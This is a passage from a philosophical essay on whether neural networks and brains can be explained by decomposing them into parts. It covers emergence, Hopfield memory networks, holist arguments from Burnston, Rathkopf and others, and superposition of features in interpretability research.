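A property is organisationally emergent if it depends on how the parts are arranged, and so is not just the sum of their properties. Povich and Craver's example is a pair of stacked toothpicks that can catapult a raisin, which neither toothpick can do alone. Someone who knows how stiff the toothpicks are and how they are stacked can still explain why the raisin flies. The exclusive-or network is emergent in this sense, and so is nearly every machine, since very few properties are mere sums.

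The behaviour of a whole is epistemically emergent if investigators cannot predict it from what they know about the parts. They may have overlooked a variable, they may not know how the variables interact, or the calculation may be too hard for human minds and current tools. This kind of emergence can disappear as knowledge improves, even if the system stays the same.

Ontic emergence is much stronger, because the whole has a property that its parts, their activities and their organisation are not sufficient to explain, however much anyone knows about them. Some philosophers believe that life or consciousness is emergent in this way. Povich and Craver are suspicious of the idea and point out that sharing a name with the other two kinds of emergence doesn't make it more plausible.

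Only ontic emergence rules out explanation by parts. Povich and Craver separate two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a mechanism's behaviour is more than the sum of what its parts do, and whether it is more than the organised interaction of those parts in their setting. The answer to the first is always yes, because organisation matters in any mechanism. The answer to the second seems to be no, which they illustrate with a mousetrap. Once the trigger goes down, the catch slides and the bar completes its arc, the trap has fired, and nothing more needs to happen.

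The same holds for a neural network, since its input and weights determine its output. Its parts and their organisation therefore determine every capacity that consists in giving certain outputs for certain inputs, such as adding or translating. A holist who thinks decomposition fails for networks can appeal to organisational emergence, which does not prevent explanation, or to epistemic emergence, which may prevent people from finding or following an explanation.

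### Abilities that appear abruptly

Researchers who study language models often use "emergence" in a fourth way. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that large models have but small ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small models. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of three-digit addition. On one test, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

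Some of these jumps may come from the way researchers score the tests. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that several became gradual improvements under more continuous measures, although other researchers doubt that this holds generally. To see how scoring can produce a jump, suppose that a four-digit answer counts only if every digit is right, and that a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would then correspond to chances of about 32%, 53% and 95% per digit, a much steadier rise.

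Krakauer and colleagues argue that abruptness has little to do with emergence as other sciences understand it. Their standard example is a fluid, whose flow physicists can predict from a few bulk properties without tracking each molecule's position and momentum. Krakauer and colleagues would call a language model's capacity emergent only if the network had formed coarse-grained variables, each summarising many details, that were enough to predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations. Such variables could form gradually. A program that works only when its last piece is in place will improve suddenly, but they do not count this as emergence. Researchers therefore cannot determine from test scores whether a capacity is emergent and have to look inside the network.

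Emergence in this sense would help in decomposing a network, because a variable that summarises many units is a good candidate for a component larger than a unit. Abruptness matters less, because it concerns how a capacity changes from one model to the next, while a functional decomposition has to explain how a particular model works.

### Mechanisms without intermediate levels

A mechanism has an intermediate level if some of its components are themselves organised groups of smaller parts, as a car has an engine and an engine has cylinders. The regular networks of simple nodes that Povich and Craver mention have no intermediate level. Povich and Craver still count such a network as a mechanism, because its nodes interact in an organised way to produce what the whole does. But any explanation of it has to go from the nodes to the whole in a single step.

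Suppose a network has 10,000 units in 100 groups of 100, and each group does one recognisable job. An investigator could explain the network by how the 100 groups fit together, and then explain any group by its 100 units, without considering more than 100 things at once. Without the groups, the investigator would have to consider all 10,000 units at once, and nearly 50 million pairs that might interact.

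The investigator would also lack a vocabulary for describing what happens between the arithmetic and the translation. When researchers say that certain attention heads in GPT-2 small detect a repeated name, they describe a job that is simpler than completing the sentence but far more sophisticated than multiplying and adding. No description of this kind would be true of a network with no intermediate level. An explanation that went straight from arithmetic to translation would rate highly on Cummins's measures, but it would explain translation only to someone who could follow how the arithmetic is organised to produce it. Without an intermediate level, we would lose our ability to understand the system, so the emergence involved is epistemic.

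It can be hard to tell whether a system has an intermediate level. McClamrock (1989), in *Holism Without Tears*, draws on the philosopher John Haugeland to suggest looking for information bottlenecks, places where much less information passes between subsystems than each uses internally. A bookkeeping program, for example, passes numbers to an arithmetic routine and receives an answer, and how the routine computes that answer does not affect the books. Like Atkinson, McClamrock notes that functional components need not be physically distinct. A company's purchasing department, for instance, may have staff in every building. A network may therefore have functional components even if it has no clusters of closely connected units.

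### A memory in eight units

The physicist John Hopfield's network is a good test of these ideas. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), he asked whether useful abilities could arise spontaneously in a large collection of simple, equivalent neurons, much as magnetic regions arise in a piece of iron. The main ability was content-addressable memory, which retrieves a whole item from part of it. Given only "& Wannier, (1941)", such a memory might return the full reference to a physics paper, and an ideal one would do so even if the name were misspelled "Vannier".

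Any two units in a Hopfield network can be connected, and each influences the other with the same weight. In the version used here, a unit's state is either 1 or −1. At random moments, each unit multiplies the other units' states by the connecting weights and adds up the results. Its state becomes 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. A pattern of states is a memory if the network stays in it once there and returns to it after small disturbances.

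Suppose that eight units have to store two patterns:

A = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)
B = (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1)

By Hopfield's storage rule, the weight between two distinct units i and j is the sum of the two patterns' products:

Tᵢⱼ = AᵢAⱼ + BᵢBⱼ.

The weight between two units is 2 if their states match in both patterns and −2 if their states differ in both. If their states match in one pattern and differ in the other, the weight is 0, and the units are not connected.

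Now start the network in pattern A with unit 1 flipped to −1. Unit 1 has a weight of 2 with unit 2, which is at 1, and weights of −2 with units 7 and 8, which are both at −1. Its input is

2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 6.

This is positive, so unit 1 switches back to 1 and the network returns to pattern A. The order in which the units update doesn't matter, because every other unit's input already has the same sign as its state.

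Hopfield also gave a general reason why such networks settle. For any set of states s, define the energy as

E = −(the sum of Tᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs of units).

The energy is low when units with a positive weight between them have the same state and units with a negative weight between them have opposite states. Pattern A has an energy of −24, and flipping unit 1 raises it to −12. Hopfield showed that, when the weights are symmetric, every switch lowers the energy. A network has a finite number of possible patterns, so it must eventually stop switching.

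The memory also survives damage. Deleting unit 2, 7 or 8 lowers the input to the flipped unit 1 from 6 to 4, and deleting any of units 3 to 6 leaves it at 6, so unit 1 switches back in every case. Ablating the other units one at a time would show that no single one is necessary for the correction, but deleting units 2, 7 and 8 together would prevent it.

### What counts as a part of the memory

All eight units together hold both pattern A and pattern B, and both patterns contribute to every weight. A decomposition that assigns each pattern to its own unit or group of units therefore fails here.

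However, each weight can be split by memory, because it is the sum of a term from A and a term from B. If a researcher subtracts B's term from every weight, the weight between units i and j becomes AᵢAⱼ. In pattern A, each unit's input is now 7 times its own state, so the network stays in A. In pattern B, each unit's input is the opposite of its state, so the first unit to update switches, and the network then moves to A or to the mirror image of A, depending on which unit that was. Subtracting B's term thus erases B and leaves A intact. Whether the memory decomposes therefore depends on what the investigator counts as a part.

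This small network also has an intermediate level. Units 1, 2, 7 and 8 connect only to one another, and so do units 3, 4, 5 and 6. Neither group holds a memory. Patterns A and B are identical on the first group and opposite on the second, so the second group's state determines which of the two the network recalls. The weights can be written exactly as a sum of one term per group or of one term per memory. Craver (2015) allows for this in *Mechanisms and Emergence*, where he says that one might draw the boundaries of mechanisms in more than one equally correct way.

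The groups exist only because the network stores so few memories. Adding a third pattern, C = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), with its own term makes every weight a sum of three numbers that are each 1 or −1. Such a sum cannot be 0, so every unit connects to every other and the groups disappear. All three patterns are stable, and subtracting B's term still erases B and leaves the other two, so the network can still be divided by memory.

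Dividing the network by memories also has limits, because the terms are separate enough to study one at a time only while the network holds few memories for its size. The eight-unit patterns are chosen so that they hardly interfere with one another, but random patterns overlap by chance, and each memory's term then disturbs the recall of the others. In Hopfield's simulations of 100 units, five random memories were almost always stable. With fifteen, about half changed to states with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed to quite different states. Adding far more memories makes all of them irretrievable.

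Some of the network's behaviour does not correspond to any single memory. When Hopfield stored five memories in 30-unit networks and started them from random states, about 10% of the runs ended in stable states that had no obvious meaning and were not among the stored patterns.

In another experiment, Hopfield replaced every positive weight with 1 and every negative weight with −1. The memory still worked, although with nine patterns it made about as many errors as the original had with twelve. The altered weights are no longer a sum of one term per memory, so subtracting a memory's term would not erase it exactly. A network can therefore keep a capacity even when its weights can't be separated this way. The storage rule specifies the terms in the original weights, but training provides no such list, so researchers who attempt parameter decomposition have to infer the components from the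 finished weights.

Even where the division by memory is exact, it does not explain how recall works. Dividing the capacity to recall A and B into a capacity to recall each is like dividing car-making into making the front and back halves of the car. It shows where each memory is stored, which is useful to someone who wants to erase one. To explain recall, we have to look at the units and their threshold rule. A flipped unit recovers because the units connected to it are in their correct states and so give it an input of the right sign.

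The threshold also makes recall nonlinear, although storage is a simple sum. Hopfield compared the network with a linear one that has learned to give one output for each of two stimuli. If the input is 60% of the first stimulus and 40% of the second, the linear network returns the same mixture of the two outputs, which is generally meaningless. Hopfield's network will, with high probability, return only the first output.

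### Haugeland's hologram

Holograms raise a similar difficulty, though they have no units at all. To make one, a technician splits a laser beam in two. Half the light reflects off an object onto a photographic plate, and the other half, called the reference beam, goes straight to the plate. The plate records the interference pattern where the two meet, which looks nothing like the object. Shining a copy of the reference beam through the plate recreates the light waves that came from the object, and an image appears. Light from each visible point of the object reaches the whole plate, so no region stores just the object's left side or its top, and a broken-off fragment still produces an image of the whole object, though a less sharp one.

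Haugeland (1978), in *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism*, brought holograms into a debate about how to explain the mind. Cognitivism is roughly the view that only internal processes of thought, in a broad sense, can explain intelligent behaviour. In the simplest cases, a cognitivist explanation divides a system into components that exchange meaningful messages, such as the parts of a chess program that propose and evaluate moves. Haugeland argued that this style of explanation differs from that of mathematical physics because it is not basically concerned with quantitative equations. Engineers can use holograms to recognise patterns. If the brain did something similar, the equations of optics might be a better model for explaining this ability than any arrangement of components exchanging messages.

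One reply is that the hologram does have parts, but they are overlapping patterns instead of regions of the plate. This follows from McClamrock's point that functional components need not be physically distinct. The light waves from the points of an object add together, so the part of the record that recreates the image is a sum of patterns, one for each point. Each pattern covers the whole plate, just as the purchasing department's staff occupy every building. A technician can also record several objects on one plate by changing the angle of the reference beam for each, then retrieve each image separately by using the matching angle.

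This reply shows that the hologram can be decomposed, but not that the decomposition explains much. The pattern for a single point does the same kind of thing as the whole hologram, and the patterns are combined simply by adding them. Most of the explanation comes from optics, which shows how a recorded interference pattern can recreate a wave. Haugeland's example therefore still counts against the idea that dividing a system into simpler capacities is always the best way to explain what it can do. It does not show that a capacity is indivisible whenever its physical basis is spread out.

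### Sixteen propositions in one network

A trained network gives the holist a better example, because nobody chose its weights by a known rule. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a network to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units between the inputs and the output, and one output unit. They encoded each proposition as a string of 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Training stopped when the network consistently gave more than 0.9 for every true proposition and less than 0.1 for every false one.

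Ramsey and colleagues found no part of the network that stored any particular proposition. Every answer depends on many weights and hidden units, and each of these helps to encode many propositions. The researchers then trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no identifiable group of differences corresponded to the new proposition.

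Ramsey and colleagues were targeting the everyday view that beliefs are separate states that people can gain or lose one at a time, and that one belief can cause an action while another plays no part. Suppose a detective knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, and concludes that a butler who claims to have used both is lying. On the everyday view, there is a fact about whether the detective relied on the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. Ramsey and colleagues argue that in a network like theirs, it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition led to the conclusion. They conclude that if human memory works this way, beliefs as we ordinarily understand them do not exist, but they take no position on whether it does.

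Critics have questioned the step from the network to beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares it with arguing that there are no tables because quantum physics does not include them. Ramsey and colleagues themselves considered a reply that matters more for functional decomposition, which is that the network might encode its propositions separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor, similarly, may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory and still delete it without affecting the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they held that it was up to critics to show that a hidden encoding was likely.

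Critics of the holist argument may be able to decompose the capacity without finding a hidden encoding of each proposition. The network correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although it was trained on neither. A store of sixteen separate facts would not produce these answers. All sixteen training answers and the two new ones follow from a single rule: dogs and cats have fur, paws, fleas and legs, and fish have scales, fins and gills. To apply this rule, a system has to determine whether the animal is a fish and whether the property belongs to fish, then answer "true" if the two results match. This last step is exclusive-or with its answers reversed.

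The codes that Ramsey and colleagues chose make the first two steps easy. The third digit is 1 for fish and 0 for dogs and cats. The codes for fur, paws, fleas and legs contain at least four 1s, while those for scales, fins and gills contain only two. Simple units could therefore make both distinctions, the first from a single digit and the second from the number of 1s. On this analysis, no part of the network would hold the proposition that dogs have fur, as Ramsey and colleagues say, but the capacity would still divide into simpler ones.

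The analysis shows only that the task can be done this way, but the trained network may use a different method. To find out whether it uses this one, a researcher could check whether the activations of the four hidden units separate fish from other animals and fish properties from other properties, then alter those activations to see whether the answers change as the rule predicts.

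## The argument that complex systems cannot be decomposed

Ramsey and colleagues drew their conclusion from the way one small network stored its propositions. Other philosophers argue more generally, usually about the brain, that the parts of a complex system depend on one another too much for decomposition to work. The philosopher Daniel Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, calls this a holist inference. It has five steps:

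1. Decomposing a system requires parts whose functions investigators can state without referring to the rest of the system.
2. In complex systems, what a part does depends on its context, its interactions with other parts and the structure of the whole network.
3. Therefore nobody can decompose complex systems.
4. Mechanistic explanation requires decomposition.
5. Therefore researchers have to explain complex systems in another way, through their dynamics or their network structure.

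Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and Schierwagen's claim about integrated systems is a version of it. Step 5 also assumes that another kind of explanation is available, which the failure of mechanistic explanation doesn't guarantee. Holists support this assumption with examples of research.

Few dispute step 2. Burnston accepts it and cites a 2010 review of brain-imaging studies, in which the average cortical area took part in at least nine distinct types of task. The disagreement is about steps 1 and 4, and about whether dynamics and network structure are alternatives to decomposition.

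### What holists offer instead

Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, define mechanistic explanation by localisation and decomposition. They argue that neuroscientists who study large brain networks give explanations that fit neither. In their view, these explanations rest on the network's properties and on how its activity changes over time. According to Burnston, they apply this argument to cognitive capacities and to conditions such as schizophrenia and autism. They accept that the brain has parts, such as different types of cell, but deny that assigning functions to those parts explains these phenomena.

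*Emergence in the brain, Part I*, a post based on the 2022 book *The Entangled Brain*, discusses how an animal that has learned to expect a shock after a light can unlearn this when the shocks stop. The post raises the possibility that neuroscientists could study each brain region involved separately and still not work out that the regions together do this. It recommends recording from many regions at once to find out what they compute collectively. This is good advice for studying such a system, but it doesn't show that the system can't be decomposed. The exclusive-or network can be decomposed, even though studying its two units separately would not reveal what they do together.

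An explanation by dynamics describes how a system's state changes over time, usually with equations. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, discusses a well-known example, a 1985 model by Haken, Kelso and Bunz of people moving both index fingers back and forth. At low speeds people can keep up either of two patterns. The fingers may point inwards and outwards together, or move in parallel like windscreen wipers. At high speeds only the first pattern is stable. Let φ be the phase difference between the fingers, which is 0° in the first pattern and 180° in the second. The model is

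rate of change of φ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where b/a falls as the fingers move faster. A small deviation d from 180° changes at the rate (a − 4b)d, so it shrinks only if b/a is above 1/4. A small deviation from 0° changes at the rate −(a + 4b)d, so it always shrinks. The parallel pattern therefore becomes unstable once the fingers move fast enough for b/a to fall below 1/4. The equation predicts the switch without mentioning muscles or neurons.

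Rathkopf (2015), in *Network representation and complex systems*, finds the alternative in network structure. Two measures matter most. The characteristic path length is the smallest number of links between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. The clustering coefficient is the probability that two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a ring and each meets only the ten nearest. The characteristic path length is about 50, and two of a person's contacts have a two-in-three chance of meeting each other. If everyone instead met about ten people chosen at random, the path length would be about 3 and the chance about 1 in 100.

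In 1998, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed that replacing a few of the ring's links with random ones greatly shortens the paths but hardly reduces the clustering. They found both short paths and high clustering in the nervous system of a worm and in the power grid of the western United States. In their simulations, a few random links also let diseases that were much less infectious reach half the population. This explains why a disease can spread quickly even when most people mix within small groups.

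Rathkopf argues that decomposition cannot explain this. He calls a system non-decomposable if the behaviour of any part, even over a short time, depends on the behaviour of many other individual parts. A cluster of people does not count as an independent part, because its members' risk depends immediately on whom they meet outside it. Each person could be treated as a separate part, but Rathkopf considers this a degenerate case of decomposition, since the point of decomposing a system is to avoid representing every element.

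Some network measures depend on every link, so a single number for one link can summarise the structure of the whole network. The betweenness of a link is the proportion of shortest paths that pass through it. Suppose six road junctions form two triangles, with one road joining a corner of one to a corner of the other. The shortest route between 9 of the 15 pairs of junctions uses the joining road, so its betweenness is 9/15. The road opposite the joining corner in each triangle has a betweenness of only 1/15. Rathkopf reports that researchers predicted traffic in San Francisco and Boston better when they considered how central each road was, as well as how many people wanted to reach the places along it.

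Rathkopf proposes using mechanistic explanation for nearly decomposable systems and network explanation for large systems that are far from decomposable. He quotes Bechtel and Richardson's concession that when organisation matters enough and the parts' distinct functions matter little, "decomposition and localization have to be surrendered". But an epidemic is an unusually favourable example for the holist, because everyone in the model does the same thing by catching the disease and passing it on. The attention heads of GPT-2 small, by contrast, do different things. The usefulness of a measure of the whole network does not show that its parts lack distinct functions.

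### Parts that continuously shape one another

Another version of the argument starts from mutual influence. Clark (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, illustrates it with ballroom dancing, in which each partner's movements constantly affect and respond to the other's. Windsurfers and their sails influence each other in the same way. Tim van Gelder and others propose to describe such cases with coupled equations, in which the current state of each system appears in the equation for the other.

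Clark presents this mainly as an argument against explaining behaviour by internal representations, and does not accept it in general. Its examples all involve something that is present throughout and continuously drives the behaviour. But people can also think about things that are absent, as when they plan next year's holiday or count the windows of a former home from memory. Clark takes more seriously the possibility that processes inside the brain are too spread out in space and time for researchers to isolate, but treats this as a question for experiments.

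Michael Wheeler, whom Zednik quotes, applies the argument to a system's own parts. Wheeler says that specifying a distinct role for each part becomes "progressively more difficult" as the parts influence each other more. This supports a weaker conclusion than step 3, because specifying the roles could be difficult but still possible.

### Atomism and contextualism

Burnston's main objection is to step 1. He calls the view behind it atomism and divides it into two claims. The first is that investigators should specify a part's function with little reference to the surrounding system. The second is that they should explain the system by these functions, and never the other way round. Atomists can accept that a part needs suitable conditions, as a muscle fibre that moves a hand needs signals from a nerve and a hand to move. But on their view, a change in conditions can stop the part from performing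 its function but can't give it a different one.

Burnston does not think that decomposition requires atomism, the view that each part has one function and everything the system does is some recombination of a fixed list of functions. Atomism would make explanation much easier if it were true, but Burnston agrees with the holists that context-dependence makes it impossible in complex systems.

Burnston's alternative, contextualism, requires that investigators can say what a part does within a given context, and that different parts differ in how their functions vary between contexts. His example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that textbooks describe as representing motion. Later experiments showed that 94% of its cells also respond selectively to depth. The activity of these cells predicts how animals judge depth, and stimulating them alters those judgements. Researchers cannot assign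 motion and depth to separate groups of cells within MT, because nearly all the cells respond to both. But they can still say what MT represents in a given task, and how this differs from what other visual areas represent.

A single artificial unit can also change its function in this way. Take the exclusive-or network's second unit and add a third input, c, that represents the context:

h = ReLU(x1 + x2 + c − 1).

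When c is 0, the unit detects whether both x1 and x2 are on. When c is 1, it counts how many of them are on. Two separate units did these jobs in the original network. The unit's contribution to the capacity therefore changes with context. An atomist could reply that the unit always does the same arithmetic and so has only one function. Every unit in a trained network does the same arithmetic each time, because its weights stay fixed after training, but the arithmetic alone doesn't show what the unit contributes to the capacity.

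### Functions carried by brain rhythms

Burnston uses brain rhythms to show that neuroscientists do decompose context-sensitive systems. The electrical activity around a group of neurons rises and falls at several frequencies, and a neuron's firing can depend on the frequency, phase or strength of this activity. The same cells can therefore contribute differently depending on how their firing relates to the rhythm. Neuroscientists call this multiplexing, and it resembles the way radio stations use different frequencies to send separate signals through the same space.

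In a 2012 experiment by Ryan Canolty and colleagues, monkeys used the same motor cortex cells to reach for a target and to move a computer cursor, which they controlled through the signals an implanted electrode picked up from those cells. A cell's firing was related to the beta rhythm (12 to 30 cycles per second) differently in the two tasks, and each pattern returned whenever the monkey repeated that task. Burnston concludes that the cells help to move the arm in one context and the cursor in the other.

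This experiment is good evidence that a part's function can shift without becoming indefinite. It is weaker evidence for decomposition, because "moving the cursor" describes the whole task rather than a simpler capacity within it. A study of decision-making by Markus Siegel and colleagues provides better evidence for decomposition. People watched moving dots, waited, and then reported the direction of motion. Visual and motor areas were most active in different parts of the task. During the wait, frontal and parietal areas synchronised at beta frequencies. The strength of this synchrony predicted whether the answer would be correct, but not which answer the person would give. The researchers therefore proposed that these areas keep the evidence available until the person responds. On this account, the network has a division of labour even though its areas influence one another in both directions.

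Burnston's memory example is a direct reply to Rathkopf. In experiments by Andrew Watrous, Arne Ekstrom and colleagues, people drove a virtual passenger between shops and then answered questions about which shops were close together or which they had visited first. A region that includes the hippocampus synchronised with frontal and parietal areas in both tasks, but at 1 to 4 cycles per second for questions about space and 7 to 10 for questions about time. The researchers used betweenness and similar measures to identify the hippocampal region as a hub, and proposed that it coordinates the rhythm while other areas reactivate particular memories. They found this decomposition with the help of the measures that Rathkopf associates with non-decomposable systems.

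These results are mostly correlations, as Burnston acknowledges, but some experiments intervene on the rhythms. In one, disrupting the synchrony between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex impaired the ability of mice to form memories. This suggests that synchrony contributes to memory, but not that a change of rhythm switches the cells from one function to another.

### Dynamics and mechanism together

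Bechtel argues that dynamical explanation is compatible with decomposition, whereas Step 5 treats it as an alternative. Van Gelder's favourite example of a system without separate operations was James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. When the engine's flywheel turns faster, two weighted arms on a spindle swing outwards and, through a linkage, start to close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The speed and the angle of the arms continuously determine each other. But Bechtel points out that the parts perform different operations: the arms turn the speed into an angle, the linkage passes this on to the valve, and the valve controls the steam. These operations don't correspond to the steps a programmer would write for the same task, so an investigator has to discover them by studying the device.

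Dense connections don't prevent a division of labour either. Bechtel cites a 1991 map of the macaque monkey's visual system with 32 regions and about a third of all possible connections between them, most of which run both ways. Researchers have nevertheless found that some regions process colour and others shape or motion. In a later paper, *The compatibility of complex systems and reduction* (2001), Bechtel goes further and argues that decomposition and localisation provide the foundation for dynamical analysis. For example, to write equations for the governor's speed and the angle of its arms, someone first has to identify the wheel and the arms as the parts that matter. Network analysis can play a similar role. *Network Organization in Health and Disease* (2013) treats graph theory as a way to study how the many parts of a mechanism are organised.

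Zednik argues that many dynamical explanations describe mechanisms. The finger model is an exception, since its variables describe only the behaviour it predicts. It does not explain why the fingers follow the equation or when they would stop following it. By Cummins's standard, the behaviour it describes is an effect that still needs explaining. Zednik contrasts the finger model with Esther Thelen and colleagues' model of why infants keep reaching for a place where they previously found a toy. Their equation adds up influences from the layout of the task, the latest cue and the memory of earlier reaches, so it divides reaching into simpler processes.

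Zednik's main example of mutual influence is a 2003 simulation by Randall Beer. An agent with 14 neurons moves left and right as an object falls towards it. Artificial evolution had produced a network that makes the agent catch circles and avoid diamonds. The agent scans from side to side before settling in one position, and its movements and sensory input affect each other throughout. To separate the two, Beer calculated how fast and in which direction the agent would eventually move if its sensory input stayed constant, for every position of the object relative to the agent.

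Beer then traced the agent's real paths across the resulting map. The agent reverses if it spends long enough in a region that favours the opposite direction, and overshoots if it crosses the region too quickly. Scanning consists of these reversals and overshoots. The map can also be used to predict the effects of interventions. For example, shrinking its central region makes the agent avoid more objects, and enlarging it makes the agent catch more. Beer went on to break down the map for circles into contributions from four neurons, and the sum of these contributions closely resembles the whole map.

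A researcher can learn what one side does by holding the other constant in this way, even if the two never stop influencing each other in practice. Continuous mutual influence therefore does not by itself rule out decomposition. Zednik acknowledges that it is unclear how far Beer's methods will extend to larger and more realistic systems.

### Whether contextualism keeps enough of the original idea

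A holist may object that mechanists keep the term "mechanistic explanation" but give up what made it distinctive. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, the follow-up to Silberstein and Chemero's paper, poses a dilemma. If mechanistic explanation requires localisation and decomposition, it fails for many complex systems, but if it doesn't, there may be nothing left to distinguish it from other causal or dynamical explanations. Anderson takes the second option in *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, using a type of retinal cell to argue that some good mechanistic explanations in neuroscience don't fit the model of explaining a system by its parts and their organisation.

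Burnston instead keeps step 4 and rejects step 1. He agrees that decomposition is what makes an explanation mechanistic, but denies that it has to be atomist. This avoids the dilemma only if contextualist decomposition is informative, which is not guaranteed. Suppose that ten yes-or-no features of a situation could affect what a part does, giving 1,024 possible contexts. If only two features matter, four entries are enough to describe the part. If all ten matter and there is no pattern, describing that part alone takes 1,024 entries, and with twenty features it takes more than a million. A list like that would explain very little, even if every entry were true.

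The list would be even less useful if investigators could identify a context only by what the part did in it. They could then always defend a claim about the part's function by saying that the context had changed. Investigators therefore need to describe contexts independently of the behaviour those contexts are supposed to explain.

Burnston considers the worry that contextualism would leave only a "hodgepodge of single cases". He replies that functions often stay the same across many contexts, and that investigators have to discover this by experiment. The visual area MT represents depth whether or not the object is moving, so a researcher studying depth doesn't need separate descriptions of MT's function for moving and stationary objects.

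A function that does change can still follow a rule. For example, one formula covers both jobs of the unit with the added input c. The formula also predicts what the unit will do in a context nobody has tried. If c is −1, the unit will not respond, whatever x1 and x2 are.

Neuroscientists have found a similar rule in MT. Burnston's *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* describes a 2008 experiment in which Marlene Cohen and William Newsome recorded pairs of cells as monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. One cell might prefer motion up and to the left, and the other motion up and to the right. The two cells then favour the same answer when the monkey has to choose between up and down, but opposite answers when it has to choose between left and right. The random fluctuations in the two cells' activity were more strongly correlated when they favoured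 the same answer. One rule, that cells work together when they favour the same answer and compete when they don't, covers many pairs of cells and many tasks.

### Finding what changes the function

An explanation is better still if it shows how the system brings about the change. Burnston gives the example of a board on which a ball bounces down between pegs that a hidden lever can rearrange. The arrangement of the pegs determines which routes the ball can take, and someone who knows what the lever does and how a ball bounces off a peg can understand why. Burnston argues that the brain has counterparts of the lever, namely parts that recognise a context and parts that change what they do in response.

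In a 2020 study, researchers trained mice to compare two stimuli separated by a delay, and to lick to the left if they matched and to the right if they didn't. During the delay, disrupting an area that controls licking impaired performance. Disrupting a frontal area, the orbitofrontal cortex, impaired performance only while the first stimulus was present. Disrupting the licking area did not impair simpler tasks in which a stimulus always called for the same response. The frontal area therefore seems to pass on information about the first stimulus, and the licking area seems to use it to make the decision, rather than only carrying out a decision made in frontal areas.

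This experiment also bears on Silberstein's complaint that mechanists and holists may accept the same facts and merely describe them differently. Burnston replies that the two views lead to different research. A mechanist expects to improve the explanation by looking for the parts that detect and respond to context, whereas a holist who thinks decomposition has failed has no reason to look for them.

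Explaining what set the context for a part could lead to a regress, because an investigator may then have to explain what set the context for that, and so on. Burnston accepts that this could make some systems impossible to separate from their history, but considers it an empirical question. He suggests that periods of weak rhythm in the brain may reset the system between tasks. In a transformer processing a given text, the regress ends at the input, because everything that sets a component's context comes from the text and the fixed weights.

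The holist argument succeeds against atomism, because step 2 is true of many systems and is incompatible with atomism. It fails against decomposition in general, because step 1 is false if investigators can assign functions within contexts. A holist could replace step 1 with the more plausible requirement that a useful decomposition must describe the relevant contexts compactly. But then step 3 no longer follows, since a part's function can depend on context and still follow a short rule. The holist would have to show that no such rule exists for the particular system. Whether one exists may depend on how investigators divide the system, because behaviour that looks irregular in single units can follow a simple rule in combinations of them.

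## Choosing better parts: features and parameter components

Most researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks accept that single units rarely have fixed jobs, and conclude that networks should be divided into different parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that neurons in artificial networks and in animal brains often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Attention heads do too, and some of what a language model represents may span several layers. Some neurons are exceptions, such as the curve detectors that Rabiza describes in the image classifier InceptionV1.

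Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both clowns and tax law, its activation does not show which of them the input contains, and ablating it disturbs how the network handles both. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons.

### Three features in two units

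Suppose that a layer has two units, which pass on their weighted sums without applying ReLU, and that it has to represent three features. It can give each feature its own direction in the space of activations:

- Feature 1: (1, 0)
- Feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The directions are 120° apart. The layer represents an input by adding the directions of the features that are present. The first unit's activation is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for either of the others, so the unit responds to all three features.

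To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adds the results and applies ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right features show up, but at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and the readings are all 0. Researchers call these errors interference.

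Superposition therefore works best when features are rare. Suppose each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each feature is present in half of inputs, that figure rises to 57%. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied small networks that had to represent many rare features with a few units, and found that training can arrange the features' directions as regular polygons, like the triangle here.

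### Features as directions that add

The example relies on a hypothesis that many researchers apply to large networks as well. It holds that a layer's activation vector a is approximately a sum,

a ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ,

where each d is the direction of a feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present. Early evidence came from Word2vec, a 2013 network that assigns a vector to each word. As Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, recounts, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The same worked for other pairs, such as "uncle" and "aunt", which suggests that one direction represents gender.

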